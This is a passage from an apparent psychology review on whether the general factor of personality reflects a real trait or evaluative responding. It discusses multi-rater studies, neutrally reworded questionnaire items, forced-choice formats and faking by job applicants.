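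Other correlations in the same data fit a general factor less well. People who rated themselves as more extraverted tended to get higher ratings from colleagues for emotional stability (.22) but lower ones for conscientiousness (−.25). The five correlations between self-rated extraversion or agreeableness and a colleague-rated trait from the other metatrait average about −.01.

### A null result and a reply to it

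The clearest evidence against the traits being correlated comes from Biesanz and West (2004), *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*. In their study, 256 students rated themselves, and a peer and a parent also rated each student. Ratings of different traits by the same person correlated .30 on average, as did ratings of the same trait by different people. Ratings of different traits by different people correlated only .05 on average, ignoring sign.

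If the traits had really correlated .30, the last figure should have been about .09. With 256 people, a true correlation of zero has a standard error of about .06, so a set of such correlations would average about .05 in absolute size by chance. None of the latent correlations was statistically significant. When each trait is scored toward its desirable end, the ten correlations average about zero.

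Each latent correlation is imprecise, because dividing by .30 more than triples the sampling error. Biesanz and West could easily have missed a real correlation of .20 between a given pair of traits. But if a general factor raised all ten correlations, their average would be unlikely to be zero.

Two years later DeYoung reported a different result. He studied 490 people from the community, each with reports from four informants, and modelled the Big Five as what the four reports had in common. The traits were still correlated and formed two factors, Stability and Plasticity, which were independent of each other. The two studies therefore differ on Stability and Plasticity, but neither supports a single factor above them.

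In comments on Replication Index, DeYoung attributes the difference to agreement between raters, which he says was considerably lower in Biesanz and West's sample and presumably weakened their latent correlations. Their figure of .30 is low, since self-ratings and informant ratings usually correlate between .40 and .60 on standard questionnaires. DeYoung had also compared the Big Five Inventory, which uses short phrases, with the Mini-Markers, which use single adjectives, in his own sample. The Mini-Markers produced lower agreement, weaker correlations among the Big Five and less distinct metatraits.

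It makes sense that adjectives would lower agreement, since "thorough" leaves more to raters' judgement than "Does a thorough job", an item from the Big Five Inventory. But lower agreement does not by itself lower latent correlations. Suppose agreement drops from .50 to .30 because raters answer less carefully. Two traits with a true correlation of .30 will then correlate .09 across raters instead of .15, but dividing .09 by the new agreement of .30 still gives a latent correlation of .30.

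DeYoung's explanation requires that the raters disagreed for some reason other than carelessness. Adjectives may capture only part of each trait and miss the part that makes the traits correlate. Parents and peers may also see a student in such different situations that their ratings agree on little except a few conspicuous habits. Either is possible, but his comparison of questionnaires shows only that low agreement and weak correlations occurred together.

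### One factor or two

Şimşek, Koydemir and Schütz (2012), in *A multigroup multitrait-multimethod study in two countries*, compared the one-factor and two-factor models. They recruited 151 students in Germany and 72 in Turkey, who completed the Big Five Inventory and each nominated two informants who knew them well. Two thirds of the informants were close friends and the rest were relatives. The models let the errors in each rater's five trait ratings correlate freely, which should absorb that rater's halo.

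The table gives chi-square for four models. It measures how far a model is from the data, so lower values are better.

| | Germany | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Five freely correlated traits | 74.1 | 57.8 |
| Stability and Plasticity | 75.2 | 63.8 |
| One general factor | 108.9 | 116.3 |
| Five uncorrelated traits | 117.4 | 119.7 |

A two-factor model fitted almost as well as a model that let all the traits correlate freely. A model with one general factor fitted hardly better than one that assumed the traits were unrelated. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the general factor, because the reported degrees of freedom imply that its model had only two adjustable values for the relations among traits, while the two-factor model had five. An ordinary general-factor model would have had five adjustable loadings.

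It would probably still have fitted badly, given the latent correlations. In the two countries together, extraversion correlated .43 with openness, and the three Stability traits correlated .28, .38 and .53 with each other. The six correlations of extraversion and openness with the Stability traits averaged .08, compared with .175 in the single-rater data of the 2010 meta-analysis. Şimşek and colleagues found a small, positive but nonsignificant correlation between Stability and Plasticity, but their sample of 223 people was too small to rule out a weak general factor.

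Some of the correlation within the two groups could come from overlap between the scales, and adding a second rater does not correct for that. DeYoung used the Big Five Inventory, as did Şimşek and colleagues. Schimmack reports on Replication Index that when he modelled the inventory's individual items in an online sample, four of the nine agreeableness items also loaded weakly on neuroticism.

Other studies have mostly failed to find a single factor across raters. Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012) meta-analysed multi-rater studies in *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*. They found only weak support for a general factor, and two factors fitted better. They concluded that the rating method affects the correlations among the Big Five but the traits are not independent. DeYoung considers this meta-analysis much more extensive evidence than his own study. Danay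 and Ziegler (2011) also found no general factor across self-reports and peer reports.

Riemann and Kandler (2010), in *Construct Validation Using Multitrait-Multimethod-Twin Data*, added twins to the design. They used self-reports and peer reports on the NEO-PI-R and found no support for a general factor. Even Stability was at most a weak trait. They also found genetic effects on the method factors, the parts of the ratings specific to self-reports or to peer reports.

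Heritability is poor evidence that a general factor found in self-reports is a real trait, because twins may have inherited a tendency to describe themselves generously. But they may also have inherited real qualities that only one kind of rater notices.

### Why total scores agree anyway

Supporters can answer that general factors from different raters do correlate. *A General Factor of Personality From Multitrait–Multimethod Data and Cross-National Twins* (Rushton and colleagues, 2009) reported a general factor across raters, and Loehlin and Horn (2012) found one across self-reports and peer reports. Hendrikson's correlation of .46 between self-ratings and informants' ratings is also consistent with this. But agreement on separate traits could explain some of these results.

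Two raters' general factor scores can correlate just because the raters agree about each separate trait. If the score is the sum of five standardised traits, Biesanz and West's average correlation of .30 between different traits within a rater gives each rater's total a variance of 5 + 20(.30), or 11. Their average correlation between raters on the same trait is also .30. If different traits do not correlate at all across raters, the covariance between two raters' totals comes only from this agreement and is 5(.30), or 1.5. The totals still correlate 1.5/11, or .14.

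Now suppose that the traits correlate .30 in the part of the ratings that all raters share, just as they do in each rater's answers. Each of the 20 correlations between different traits across raters is then .30 × .30, or .09. The covariance rises to 1.5 + 20(.09), or 3.3, and the totals correlate 3.3/11, or .30. Raters agree about the totals exactly as much as about single traits whenever the shared part of the ratings has the same correlations as each rater's answers. The latent correlations in Biesanz and West's data averaged about zero, so their data fit the lower figure.

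A supporter of the general factor might make the stronger claim that one rater's answers about different traits correlate .30 only because of something all raters can see. If so, one rater's kindness score would also correlate .30 with another rater's diligence score, and the two raters' totals would correlate 7.5/11, or .68.

The next table compares these possibilities with one in which Stability and Plasticity exist but are unrelated. The second column uses a more typical agreement of .50.

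| What different raters see in common | Agreement .30 | Agreement .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated traits | .14 | .23 |
| Traits that correlate .40 within Stability and within Plasticity but not between them | .22 | .37 |
| Five traits that all correlate .30 | .30 | .50 |
| Everything that makes one rater's scores correlate | .68 | .77 |

Hendrikson's .46 is too high for five unrelated traits if agreement was around .50. Observers' judgements of ego-resiliency at age 23 correlated .35 to .52 with people's own general factor scores, and most of these correlations are also too high, although the observers were sorting descriptive statements, not rating five traits. These values suggest that the traits correlate to some extent across raters. However, they are well below .77, so rater-specific opinion must be inflating the factor. Two unrelated metatraits would explain much of what remains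 without that opinion.

If the general factor were the most solid part of personality, raters should agree more on total scores than on single traits, because combining traits averages out errors. But *Personality traits below facets* (Mõttus et al., 2018) suggests that raters may agree less on Stability and Plasticity than on the Big Five, and that these two factors may also be less heritable.

The German data published by Şimşek and colleagues show where agreement about total scores comes from. The next table shows what the correlation between two raters' totals would be if only their agreement about the same traits counted, then what it becomes after adding the correlations within Stability and within Plasticity. The last column adds the correlations between the two groups, which gives the actual value.

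| Raters | Same traits only | Plus correlations within the two groups | All correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self and first informant | .29 | .45 | .52 |
| Self and second informant | .29 | .40 | .40 |
| The two informants | .26 | .44 | .56 |

(The calculation assumes that a positive correlation of .20 between the second informants' ratings of neuroticism and conscientiousness has lost its minus sign. Taking it as printed would raise the figures in the last two rows by up to .02.)

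Most of the agreement between self and informant in the last column comes from separate traits and from correlations that two unrelated metatraits would produce. The correlations between the two groups, which a single factor has to explain, add only .07 and .00, so the last column doesn't show that raters agree well on the general factor. Dunkel and colleagues found in 2016 that other people's ratings of social effectiveness predict the self-reported general factor, but that prediction could also depend on warmth or confidence alone. It would have to survive a control for the separate traits before it counted as evidence of something common to all five.

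### Private knowledge and shared reputation

DeYoung reviewed the paper that introduced the halo-alpha-beta model and later posted his review on Replication Index. He pointed out that different raters often contribute separately to predicting an outcome. Each must therefore know something accurate that the others don't, so the part of a rating unique to one rater can't all be bias. An early draft of the paper attributed 60 to 80 per cent of the correlation among one rater's answers to rater-specific bias, which DeYoung thought was probably an overestimate.

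Part of the social effectiveness view could still hold if people behave differently in different settings. Someone may be patient, organised and cheerful at work but irritable and careless at home. A colleague would then give high ratings on several traits and a spouse low ones, and both would be right. A multi-rater model would attribute the difference to the raters, although it came from the person's behaviour. However, a skill that people show in one setting but not another is not the broad disposition that Rushton and van der Linden describe. It would also be unlikely to predict outcomes across different parts of life.

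Agreement can also mislead, because raters may share a wrong opinion. Friends can pick up opinions through gossip, and families can come to see one member as difficult. A multi-rater model treats all such agreement as part of the trait. The problem also affects ratings of psychiatric symptoms, where self-, parent and teacher reports of children's total problems correlate .54 on average. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* (2025) acknowledges that parents may reach a common view by talking to each other.

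The data from the German students hint at a shared reputation. The 12 correlations between Stability traits and Plasticity traits averaged .10 when the two ratings came from different informants, but only .03 when one came from the student and the other from an informant. The two informants, both chosen by the student, may well know each other, and presumably both like the student. Within a single informant's ratings, the same correlations averaged .18. If liking accounted for all of that .18, two informants' liking for the same student would need to correlate only about .55 to produce the .10.

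The difference has other possible explanations. Social effectiveness might be easier to see from outside, so that two friends notice it while the student does not. The students' own ratings also contained little of a general factor, since the correlations between the two groups averaged just .08 in those ratings. With 151 students, a gap of .07 could also be partly chance.

To separate reputation from disposition, researchers need raters who know the same person well but have never discussed them, such as a sibling and a colleague who have not met. Biesanz and West used peers and parents, who came closer to this than two friends nominated by the same student, and found no sign of a general factor in the ratings. But peers and parents also saw the student in different places, so the study could have missed a skill that the student used with friends but not at home. Observers who rate recordings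 of the same conversation without knowing the person would avoid both the influence of reputation and the difference in settings, if each observer rated only one trait.

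## Whether the factor survives neutral wording

Researchers can also test where the general factor comes from by changing the questions instead of adding raters. If the factor comes from the approval or disapproval that most trait words express, it should shrink when researchers word the items neutrally. It should survive if it comes from a disposition and the new items still measure the same traits.

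### Thrifty, stingy, generous, extravagant

Dean Peabody made the first attempt to separate description from approval in 1967, as Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, explain. He chose sets of adjectives such as thrifty, stingy, generous and extravagant. Thrifty and stingy people both hold on to their money, but only one of the words is a compliment. Thrifty and generous are both compliments, but they describe opposite behaviour. If T is how tightly someone holds on to money and H is the rater's opinion of that person, then, leaving out error,

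- thrifty = T + H
- stingy = T − H
- generous = −T + H
- extravagant = −T − H

An ordinary personality scale would run from a good word to a bad one, such as thrifty to extravagant. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives 2T + 2H. With all four words, researchers can separate T from H. Thrifty plus stingy, minus generous and extravagant, gives 4T, and thrifty plus generous, minus stingy and extravagant, gives 4H.

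Saucier and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that self-ratings agreed better with acquaintances' ratings on scales without an evaluative part than on ordinary scales. We would expect this if H differs from rater to rater.

In *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation*, Pettersson, Turkheimer and colleagues (2012) applied Peabody's design to the general factor. They had 619 people respond to 120 adjectives in 30 sets of four. One set, for achievement striving, was unambitious, easy-going, driven and workaholic. Six factors resembling the Big Five fitted the answers well, and a higher-order factor looked like the general factor. The adjectives' loadings on this higher-order factor grouped them by whether they were favourable or unfavourable, even when they described opposite behaviour. Unambitious and workaholic, for example, were both at the negative end.

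So the more readily people called themselves unambitious, the more readily they also tended to call themselves workaholics. Pettersson and colleagues consider this an implausible description of anything evolution could have favoured. A supporter could answer that people who lack Block's ego-resiliency might work obsessively for a while and then give up. But the theory would need similar explanations for why opposite faults go together in all sorts of traits, whereas a low opinion of oneself explains the pattern directly.

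When the researchers modelled evaluation as a separate factor, "driven" and "workaholic" were positively correlated, as their meanings suggest they should be. The correlations among the remaining factors were small, so the traits had little in common beyond evaluation.

### Rewriting the items

Peabody's method needs four words for every trait, and some traits lack a flattering word for one end or an unflattering word for the other. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) took a simpler approach and rephrased the items of an existing questionnaire to make the desirable answer less obvious while keeping each item about the same trait.

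Researchers identify the items that need rewriting by their popularity, which is an item's average rating after reverse-keyed items are rescored. If most people agree that they love to help others, the item probably describes something people think they ought to do. A good rewrite brings the average closer to the midpoint of the response scale. For example, "Love to help others" becomes "Have a need to help others", and "Like order" becomes "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". In the simple model of evaluation, this should also bring the correlations between items for different traits closer to zero.

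In the 2009 study, the rewritten items were much less desirable and still formed five factors. People who scored low on social desirability answered the old and new items in much the same way, while high scorers changed their answers considerably more. High scorers may have been exaggerating, but the same pattern would appear if they really were more helpful than other people without feeling a need to help.

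In a 2013 study, Bäckström and Björklund gave 70 psychology students 15 minutes to rewrite ten items each in neutral wording. Other students rated how desirable the new items were, and 127 people then answered a selection of them together with the originals. The average correlation among the five scales fell from .27 to .09, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 27.8 to 19.8 per cent. The new scales were less reliable (.72 on average, compared with .83), but that alone would have lowered the average correlation only to about .23.

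If all the correlations had been equal, the general factor would have accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in the original scales and 9 per cent in the new ones. However, they were not equal, and rewritten openness correlated −.27 with conscientiousness and −.22 with agreeableness. Whatever the new scales still had in common did not extend to all five traits. (The students' openness scale was also the least reliable, at .52.)

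The old and new versions of each scale correlated between .60 and .84, so they still measured mostly the same traits. But the two rewritten examples show how rewording can change an item's meaning. Someone who is *only* pleased by systematic order sounds rigid, and a *need* to help sounds a little compulsive. Flexible, socially skilled people might disagree with both. If many of the neutral items have a small fault like this, people high on a real general factor would score higher because of the trait and lower because of the fault, and the two effects could cancel out.

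Bäckström and Björklund (2016), in *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?*, then changed the wording in both directions. They found a robust general factor in a standard questionnaire and an unreliable one in a neutral version. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the factor returned. So the wording controls the size of the factor, and the first result was not an accident of one set of rewritten items. But the evaluative wording may also have restored some real content. Bäckström and Björklund suggest using something other than personality questionnaires to find out whether the general factor exists.

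### Neutral and standard questionnaires compared

In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) compared the Neutralized Big Five Inventory, a professionally developed neutral questionnaire, with several standard ones. The neutral questionnaire has 120 items covering 20 narrow traits, and its English and Swedish versions use different items.

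They first had 50 students rate the desirability of items from the Swedish version and from a standard questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. The standard items averaged 6.55 and the Swedish items 5.67, so even the neutrally worded items were slightly desirable. In the standard questionnaire, the more desirable a narrow trait was, the more strongly it loaded on the evaluative factor (r = .79). This matches the pattern Schimmack found in the NEO-PI-R.

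Bäckström and Björklund mainly compared how well different models fitted each questionnaire. The table gives the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. They counted a gain of more than .02 as substantial. The "trait markers" are 100 items by Goldberg, which they split into the 50 most and the 50 least evaluative.

| Questionnaire | Five unrelated traits | With a general factor | Gain |
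|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, English | .862 | .875 | .013 |
| Neutral, Swedish | .844 | .850 | .006 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | .722 | .835 | .113 |
| International Personality Item Pool, 20 narrow traits | .564 | .682 | .118 |
| Trait markers, least evaluative | .852 | .914 | .062 |
| Trait markers, most evaluative | .817 | .942 | .125 |
| NEO-PI-R, all narrow traits | .581 | .629 | .048 |
| NEO-PI-R, most evaluative narrow traits | .566 | .665 | .099 |

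A general factor improved the fit substantially for every standard questionnaire but not for either neutrally worded one. Choosing the most evaluative items or narrow traits roughly doubled the gain. The five-trait model alone fit several of these questionnaires badly (the low values in the first column), so the general factor may also include other kinds of overlap.

For the standard questionnaires, a model in which evaluation affects every narrow trait directly, with equal loadings, mostly fitted about as well as one with a general factor above the Big Five. As Bäckström and Björklund acknowledge, fit alone therefore can't show whether the factor is evaluation or a trait above the Big Five. They also found almost no support for Stability and Plasticity in any questionnaire. This is limited evidence against the two-trait view, because all the answers were self-ratings, in which a person's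 opinion of themselves can hide weaker patterns.

Supporters of the general factor have said that it appears everywhere, and according to Hengartner and colleagues, most scholars would agree that one can be identified in every assessment of personality dimensions. The English neutral questionnaire supports this in a narrow sense, since even its gain in fit of .013 was statistically significant. An evaluative factor with freely estimated loadings also improved the fit of the two neutral versions, by .048 and .036.

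But a factor can improve fit without being general. When the researchers required equal loadings, the gains in fit fell below .01. This requirement is strict, because narrow traits differ in desirability and nobody would expect evaluation to affect them all equally. The signs of the loadings are better evidence. In the Swedish neutral questionnaire, the extra factor had both positive and negative loadings, and it accounted for very little variance. So traits still correlate after rewording, but the correlations no longer all run in the desirable direction.

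### Did the neutral items lose something real?

A more serious objection is that kindness is desirable, so a neutrally worded item about kindness may not measure all of it. Saucier and colleagues, who are critics of the general factor, similarly warn that removing desirability from ratings removes important substance along with style. They recommend using non-evaluative scales alongside ordinary ones rather than instead of them.

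The 2020 data allow a partial check because 249 people answered the English neutral questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, the evaluative trait markers and a life satisfaction scale.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral scale with the same trait in the Big Five Inventory-2 | .77 | .82 | .45 | .67 | .88 |
| Trait markers with the same trait in the Big Five Inventory-2 | .75 | .88 | .88 | .79 | .90 |
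| Neutral scale with life satisfaction | .13 | .36 | .27 | .11 | .63 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 with life satisfaction | .16 | .48 | .57 | .43 | .72 |
| The same, controlling for the evaluative factor | −.08 | .26 | .38 | .20 | .55 |

Bäckström and Björklund conclude that neutral wording does not reduce the agreement between questionnaires. This is about right for openness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, but wrong for extraversion in English. The neutral extraversion scale correlated only .45 with standard extraversion, while the neutral emotional stability scale correlated .50 with it. Controlling for evaluation raised the .45 only to .47, so evaluation in the standard scale doesn't explain the poor match. The rewording seems to have changed what the scale measures. In one of their examples, "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone", but plenty of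 sociable people are at ease alone. The Swedish extraversion scale did better, correlating .69 with the trait markers.

Loss of content can't be the whole explanation, however, because openness lost its connections with the other traits without losing its content. The neutral openness scale matched the Big Five Inventory-2 as closely as the trait markers did. Yet across the neutral questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory-2, openness correlated only .08 on average with the other four traits, compared with .26 across the two standard questionnaires. (The markers were chosen for being evaluative, so an ordinary questionnaire would probably have given less than .26.)

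Conscientiousness and emotional stability also kept their content, but they continued to correlate, at .33 and .50 across the neutral questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory-2. This could be a remnant of the Stability metatrait, or it could be evaluation that the rewriting failed to remove, since the neutral emotional stability scale still correlated with all five standard scales. Even when an item is worded neutrally, few people think being anxious is as good as being calm.

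In the same data, the neutral scales predicted life satisfaction less well than the standard ones, especially for extraversion and agreeableness. Controlling for the evaluative factor also lowered the standard scales' correlations with life satisfaction and brought the two questionnaires' results closer together. Because life satisfaction was self-rated too, the standard scales may have predicted it better because some people describe both their characters and their lives favourably. Or the standard scales may have captured good qualities that make people happier. Schimmack and Kim found that halo did not predict what family members agreed on about a person's well-being, which favours the first explanation.

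Research on other outcomes found less of a loss. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* (2014) compared original and neutral versions of a full questionnaire and found that they predicted three sets of self-rated behaviours about equally well, though the original version was more strongly related to how desirable the behaviours were. Pettersson's dissertation, *Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurement* (2012), reports that personality traits were related more sensibly to people's everyday behaviour once he had controlled for evaluation. He had less success with genes, where traits explained less than one per cent of the variance with or without the control.

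If neutral wording removes a real quality, other people should be able to see that quality. In 2014 Bäckström and Björklund measured what rewording removes by taking the difference between people's answers to evaluative and neutral items. They found an evaluative factor in self-ratings and another in peers' ratings, but the two did not correlate. Bäckström reports in *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness* that people who score high on this factor when rating themselves also tend to do so when rating others. A habit of judging generously would have this effect. But the same project found that supervisors gave high scorers better performance ratings, even after controlling for the Big Five, so the factor may not be pure bias.

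Neutral wording may remove information about competence. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues found that both experts and laypeople can tell which items refer to how well someone does something, and that the answers to these items create a higher-order factor. This finding is consistent with the factor being either a product of evaluation or a real trait. Boasting about one's abilities would raise the answers to all such items, but so would social effectiveness, which is itself a kind of competence. A questionnaire that asks only what people tend to do, not how well they do it, could miss a real skill.

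### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Forced-choice questionnaires leave the items as they are and change the way people answer. Respondents see two or more statements of about equal desirability and choose the one that describes them best. Someone choosing between "I am always prepared" and "I sympathize with others' feelings" cannot claim both, and has little to gain from exaggerating either.

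In the simplest scoring, each choice adds a point to the score for the trait that the chosen statement measures. After 40 choices, everybody's five scores add up to 40. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, because they compare a person's traits with each other and not with other people's. Someone who is high on all five traits gets the same scores as someone who is low on all five, so the scores don't show the difference that a general factor would measure.

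The scoring also determines the average correlation. A total that is the same for everyone has a variance of zero. With five standardised scores and an average correlation of *r*,

5 + 20*r* = 0, so *r* = −.25

The average correlation would be −.25 even if all five traits had a strong common cause, so ipsative scores can't be used to test for a general factor. Bäckström and Björklund note that critics also object to the format because it removes real personality differences along with the bias.

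Newer methods estimate each trait from a statistical model of the choices instead of counting points. In these models, the probability of choosing the first of two statements depends on how much higher the person is on its trait than on the other statement's trait. If the two statements measure their traits equally well, raising both traits by the same amount doesn't change that probability, so the choices still provide little information about the person's general level.

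Pairing a statement from the high end of one trait with one from the low end of another would help, because the choice then depends on the sum of the two traits. But the low end of a Big Five trait is usually undesirable. Anyone who wants to make a good impression will choose "I am always prepared" over "I get stressed out easily". Bäckström and Björklund consider the newer methods promising, though they say questions about reliability remain. Peabody's adjectives could supply better pairs. For example, "cautious" marks the low end of boldness and "generous" marks the high end of generosity, and both are compliments.

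## What happens when people have a reason to look good

Job applicants answer much the same questionnaires as research volunteers, but they have more to gain by exaggerating because a potential employer will read their answers. Comparing the two groups therefore serves as a natural experiment. If impression management produces the general factor, the factor should be stronger among applicants.

### The ideal-employee factor

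Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, tested whether the Big Five fitted job applicants' answers to the NEO Five-Factor Inventory as well as they fitted non-applicants'. Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012), in *Responding to personality tests in a selection context*, report that five factors were enough for answers given for research, but applicants' answers contained a sixth. Items from several traits loaded on this factor as well as on their own trait. Schmit and Ryan called it the ideal-employee factor because the items described a hard-working, courteous, organised, active and self-reliant person. They thought that people in anonymous research describe themselves as they would to a stranger, while applicants compare each item with their idea of the employee the company wants.

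Klehe and colleagues looked for the same factor in a simulated selection process in Germany. The 149 participants, all recent or prospective graduates, spent two days applying for a job as a management trainee. The job did not exist, but they were practising for real applications, and 91 per cent reported putting themselves in an applicant's position. They scored 1.10 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and .92 higher on emotional stability than the questionnaire's norms, which came from 11,724 people with nothing at stake.

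A model with five correlated traits and an ideal-employee factor fitted their answers better than one with the five traits alone. Average loadings on the added factor were .67 for conscientiousness items, .53 for emotional stability, .34 for agreeableness, .21 for extraversion and .17 for openness. Because these loadings are uneven, the factor looks more like Stability than like a factor common to all five traits.

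Participants' answers exceeded the norm by more on items that loaded more heavily on the factor (r = .89). This is good evidence that the factor reflects what applicants exaggerate. Klehe and colleagues also found that people high on the factor had inflated their scores more (r = .70), but this means little because they estimated each person's inflation by comparing their answers with the population's, so anyone who really was diligent and calm counted as exaggerating.

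Better fit doesn't show that the factor is unique to applicants either. Bäckström and Björklund found that a general factor improved the fit of every standard questionnaire they tried, and their respondents were not applying for anything.

### Faking on instruction

Researchers can give people a reason to look good by asking them to answer as if they badly wanted a job. In a 2013 study by Carolyn MacCann, 185 students completed a HEXACO questionnaire once under ordinary instructions and once as if they wanted the job. Faking raised scores for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness by about one standard deviation, and scores for Honesty-Humility and openness by about half a standard deviation.

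MacCann, Pearce and Jiang reported in 2017 that the general factor is stronger when people are told to make a good impression, and that it also correlates more with cognitive ability. The higher correlation suggests that the factor reflects something different when people fake. To fake well, people have to work out what each item measures and which answer an employer would prefer. This is similar to taking a reasoning test, so bright people may get the highest scores.

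Schermer, Goffin and Krammer (2019), in *The General Factor of Personality and faking*, also had answers from a real application. Their participants had completed a personality questionnaire when they applied to a teacher education programme. After they were accepted, groups of them completed it again, with instructions to answer honestly, to fake good or to reproduce their original answers. In both of the study's samples, which used different questionnaires, the general factor was strongest among those told to fake, accounting for over 50 per cent of the variance. It was also strong in the original applications, but less so.

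For a factor to account for half the variance in five equally correlated traits, the correlations must be .50, or about .38 for a principal component. Both values are far above the .225 in the 2010 meta-analysis.

However, instructed faking probably exaggerates what applicants do. In a meta-analysis by Birkeland and colleagues, real applicants scored .45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and .44 higher on emotional stability, but only .11 to .16 higher on the other three traits. Students told to fake tend to raise their scores on all five.

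### Applicants who later answered for research

*Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model* (Anglim, Morse and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,613 applicants for many different jobs in Australia with 1,613 volunteers of similar age and sex. All completed a 200-item HEXACO questionnaire, and 260 applicants and 347 volunteers also completed a similar questionnaire for research an average of 1.6 years later. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the applicants scored than the volunteers.

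| | Full samples | Follow-up group, first questionnaire | Follow-up group, later questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | .86 | .68 | .07 |
| Emotionality | −.14 | .04 | .28 |
| Extraversion | .73 | .64 | .03 |
| Agreeableness | 1.06 | .94 | .36 |
| Conscientiousness | .77 | .65 | .11 |
| Openness | .09 | .04 | .00 |

Most of the applicants' advantage disappeared once they had no job to win, so they had not been much more honest or diligent than the volunteers. The later difference in emotionality probably arose because a larger share of the applicants in this smaller group were women. One of the larger differences was in Honesty-Humility, a trait that is supposed to include sincerity.

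But the applicants' traits were hardly more correlated than the volunteers'. The average correlation among the six scales, ignoring sign, was .22 for applicants and .21 for volunteers. A few pairs differed more between the groups. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were more strongly correlated among applicants (.35, compared with .19), while Honesty-Humility and extraversion were less so (.09, compared with .15).

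Exaggeration can raise averages without raising correlations. Suppose that two traits are unrelated, that each has a standard deviation of 1, and that every applicant adds one point to both scores. Both averages rise by a point, but the scores remain uncorrelated because applicants keep their positions relative to each other. Now suppose that only half of the applicants add the point, and that their real traits are no different from those of the other half. The two scores then have a covariance of .5 × .5, or .25, and each has a variance of 1.25, so they correlate .20. Exaggeration therefore creates a general factor only to the extent that people differ in how much they exaggerate.

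Anglim and colleagues estimated an evaluative factor from the individual items. Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on it than volunteers, but their scores varied less, with a standard deviation .74 times as large. Anglim and colleagues think the spread narrowed mainly because people who would normally give the least desirable answers had the most room to improve them. Students told to fake their answers may differ more in how well they do it, which would explain why their general factor grows.

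The volunteers may also have been an unusual comparison group. They were contacts of the consultancy that ran the tests, and Anglim and colleagues point out that an earlier study of the general population found an average correlation of only .13 among the HEXACO scales. The applicants' .22 is considerably higher than that. Perhaps people who deal with a recruitment consultancy present themselves professionally even in confidential research, or perhaps the two samples just differed.

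Ashton, Xia and Lee also tested for a general factor in HEXACO self-reports under different conditions of responding in 2020. Van der Linden and colleagues cite their paper alongside the one that introduced the blended-variable model. That model fits the similar correlations among Australian applicants and volunteers, since both groups answered the same items and any blends would have affected them equally. It does not explain why the factor grows when researchers tell people to fake their answers, because the items and their blends stay the same.

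### A response style or a social skill

On the evaluative view, the applicants' factor measures how much people distort their answers to look good. Supporters of the social effectiveness view can reply that a socially effective person would be good at working out what an employer wants and presenting themselves accordingly. Klehe and colleagues tested this idea with a measure of the ability to identify criteria, meaning how well people can tell what they are being assessed on.

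Over the two days, their participants gave a presentation, organised a schedule, took part in two group discussions and answered 24 questions about situations at work. Trained observers rated them on planning, leadership and cooperation, but did not tell them that these were the criteria. After each exercise, participants wrote down what they thought the observers were assessing. At the end, they judged how closely their guesses matched a list of six possible criteria, including the three real ones. In earlier studies, candidates had usually identified only a third to a half of the criteria.

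Participants who identified more of the criteria scored higher on the ideal-employee factor (a standardised coefficient of .54) and performed better in the exercises (.39). The ideal-employee factor predicted performance with a coefficient of .29, which fell to .03 when the model included the ability to identify the criteria. So people high on the factor seem to have performed better because they understood what the assessors wanted. General mental ability did not help to predict the factor in this model, which suggests that the skill is not just intelligence.

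This is the best evidence that the applicants' factor carries information about a skill, but it has two weaknesses. Participants judged for themselves how well their guesses matched the criteria, so those who rate themselves generously could have scored higher on both the ability measure and the personality questionnaire, although that would not explain why the observers rated them more highly. The more important weakness is that the observers rated performance in a selection process, where someone who can guess what assessors want should do well. Klehe and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of job performance.

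Pelt, van der Linden and Born (2017), in *How Emotional Intelligence Might Get You the Job*, also treat faking as a skill. They asked 129 undergraduates to complete a personality questionnaire honestly, then as if applying for jobs as a lawyer and a file clerk. The students adjusted their answers to suit each job. Those with higher trait emotional intelligence did this better, even after the researchers controlled for general mental ability. However, trait emotional intelligence is self-reported and correlates strongly with the general factor.

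Applicants may not need much insight into a particular job. Anglim and colleagues reanalysed a study by Dunlop and colleagues in which people judged how desirable each answer to an item would be for a nurse, a used-car salesperson, a firefighter and a job in general. On average, 45 per cent of the variance in these judgements reflected how desirable an answer was across all the jobs, and only 6 per cent reflected how its desirability varied from job to job. An applicant who picks the answers most people find desirable will therefore do nearly as well as one who has studied the job.

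### Whether faking spoils the prediction of work behaviour

Klehe and colleagues report that studies of real hiring have not found applicants' scores to be much worse than volunteers' scores at predicting later work. One might expect such a gap if applicants' exaggeration were only noise. They also report that exaggeration does change which candidates come out on top. *HEXACO personality predicts counterproductive work behavior and organizational citizenship behavior* (Anglim, Lievens and colleagues, 2018) directly compared 260 applicants with 347 volunteers. About 18 months after the personality questionnaire, participants completed a confidential survey about helpful and harmful behaviour at work. Honesty-Humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness all predicted more helpful and less harmful behaviour, and the predictions were only slightly weaker for applicants.

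A slight decline is also about what we would expect if faking were unrelated to job performance. In the earlier example, half of the applicants added a point to their scores, which raised the variance from 1 to 1.25. If a scale correlates .30 with performance when everyone is honest, and fakers perform neither better nor worse than other people, the correlation falls to .30/√1.25, or .27. The correlation would not fall at all if everyone added the same amount.

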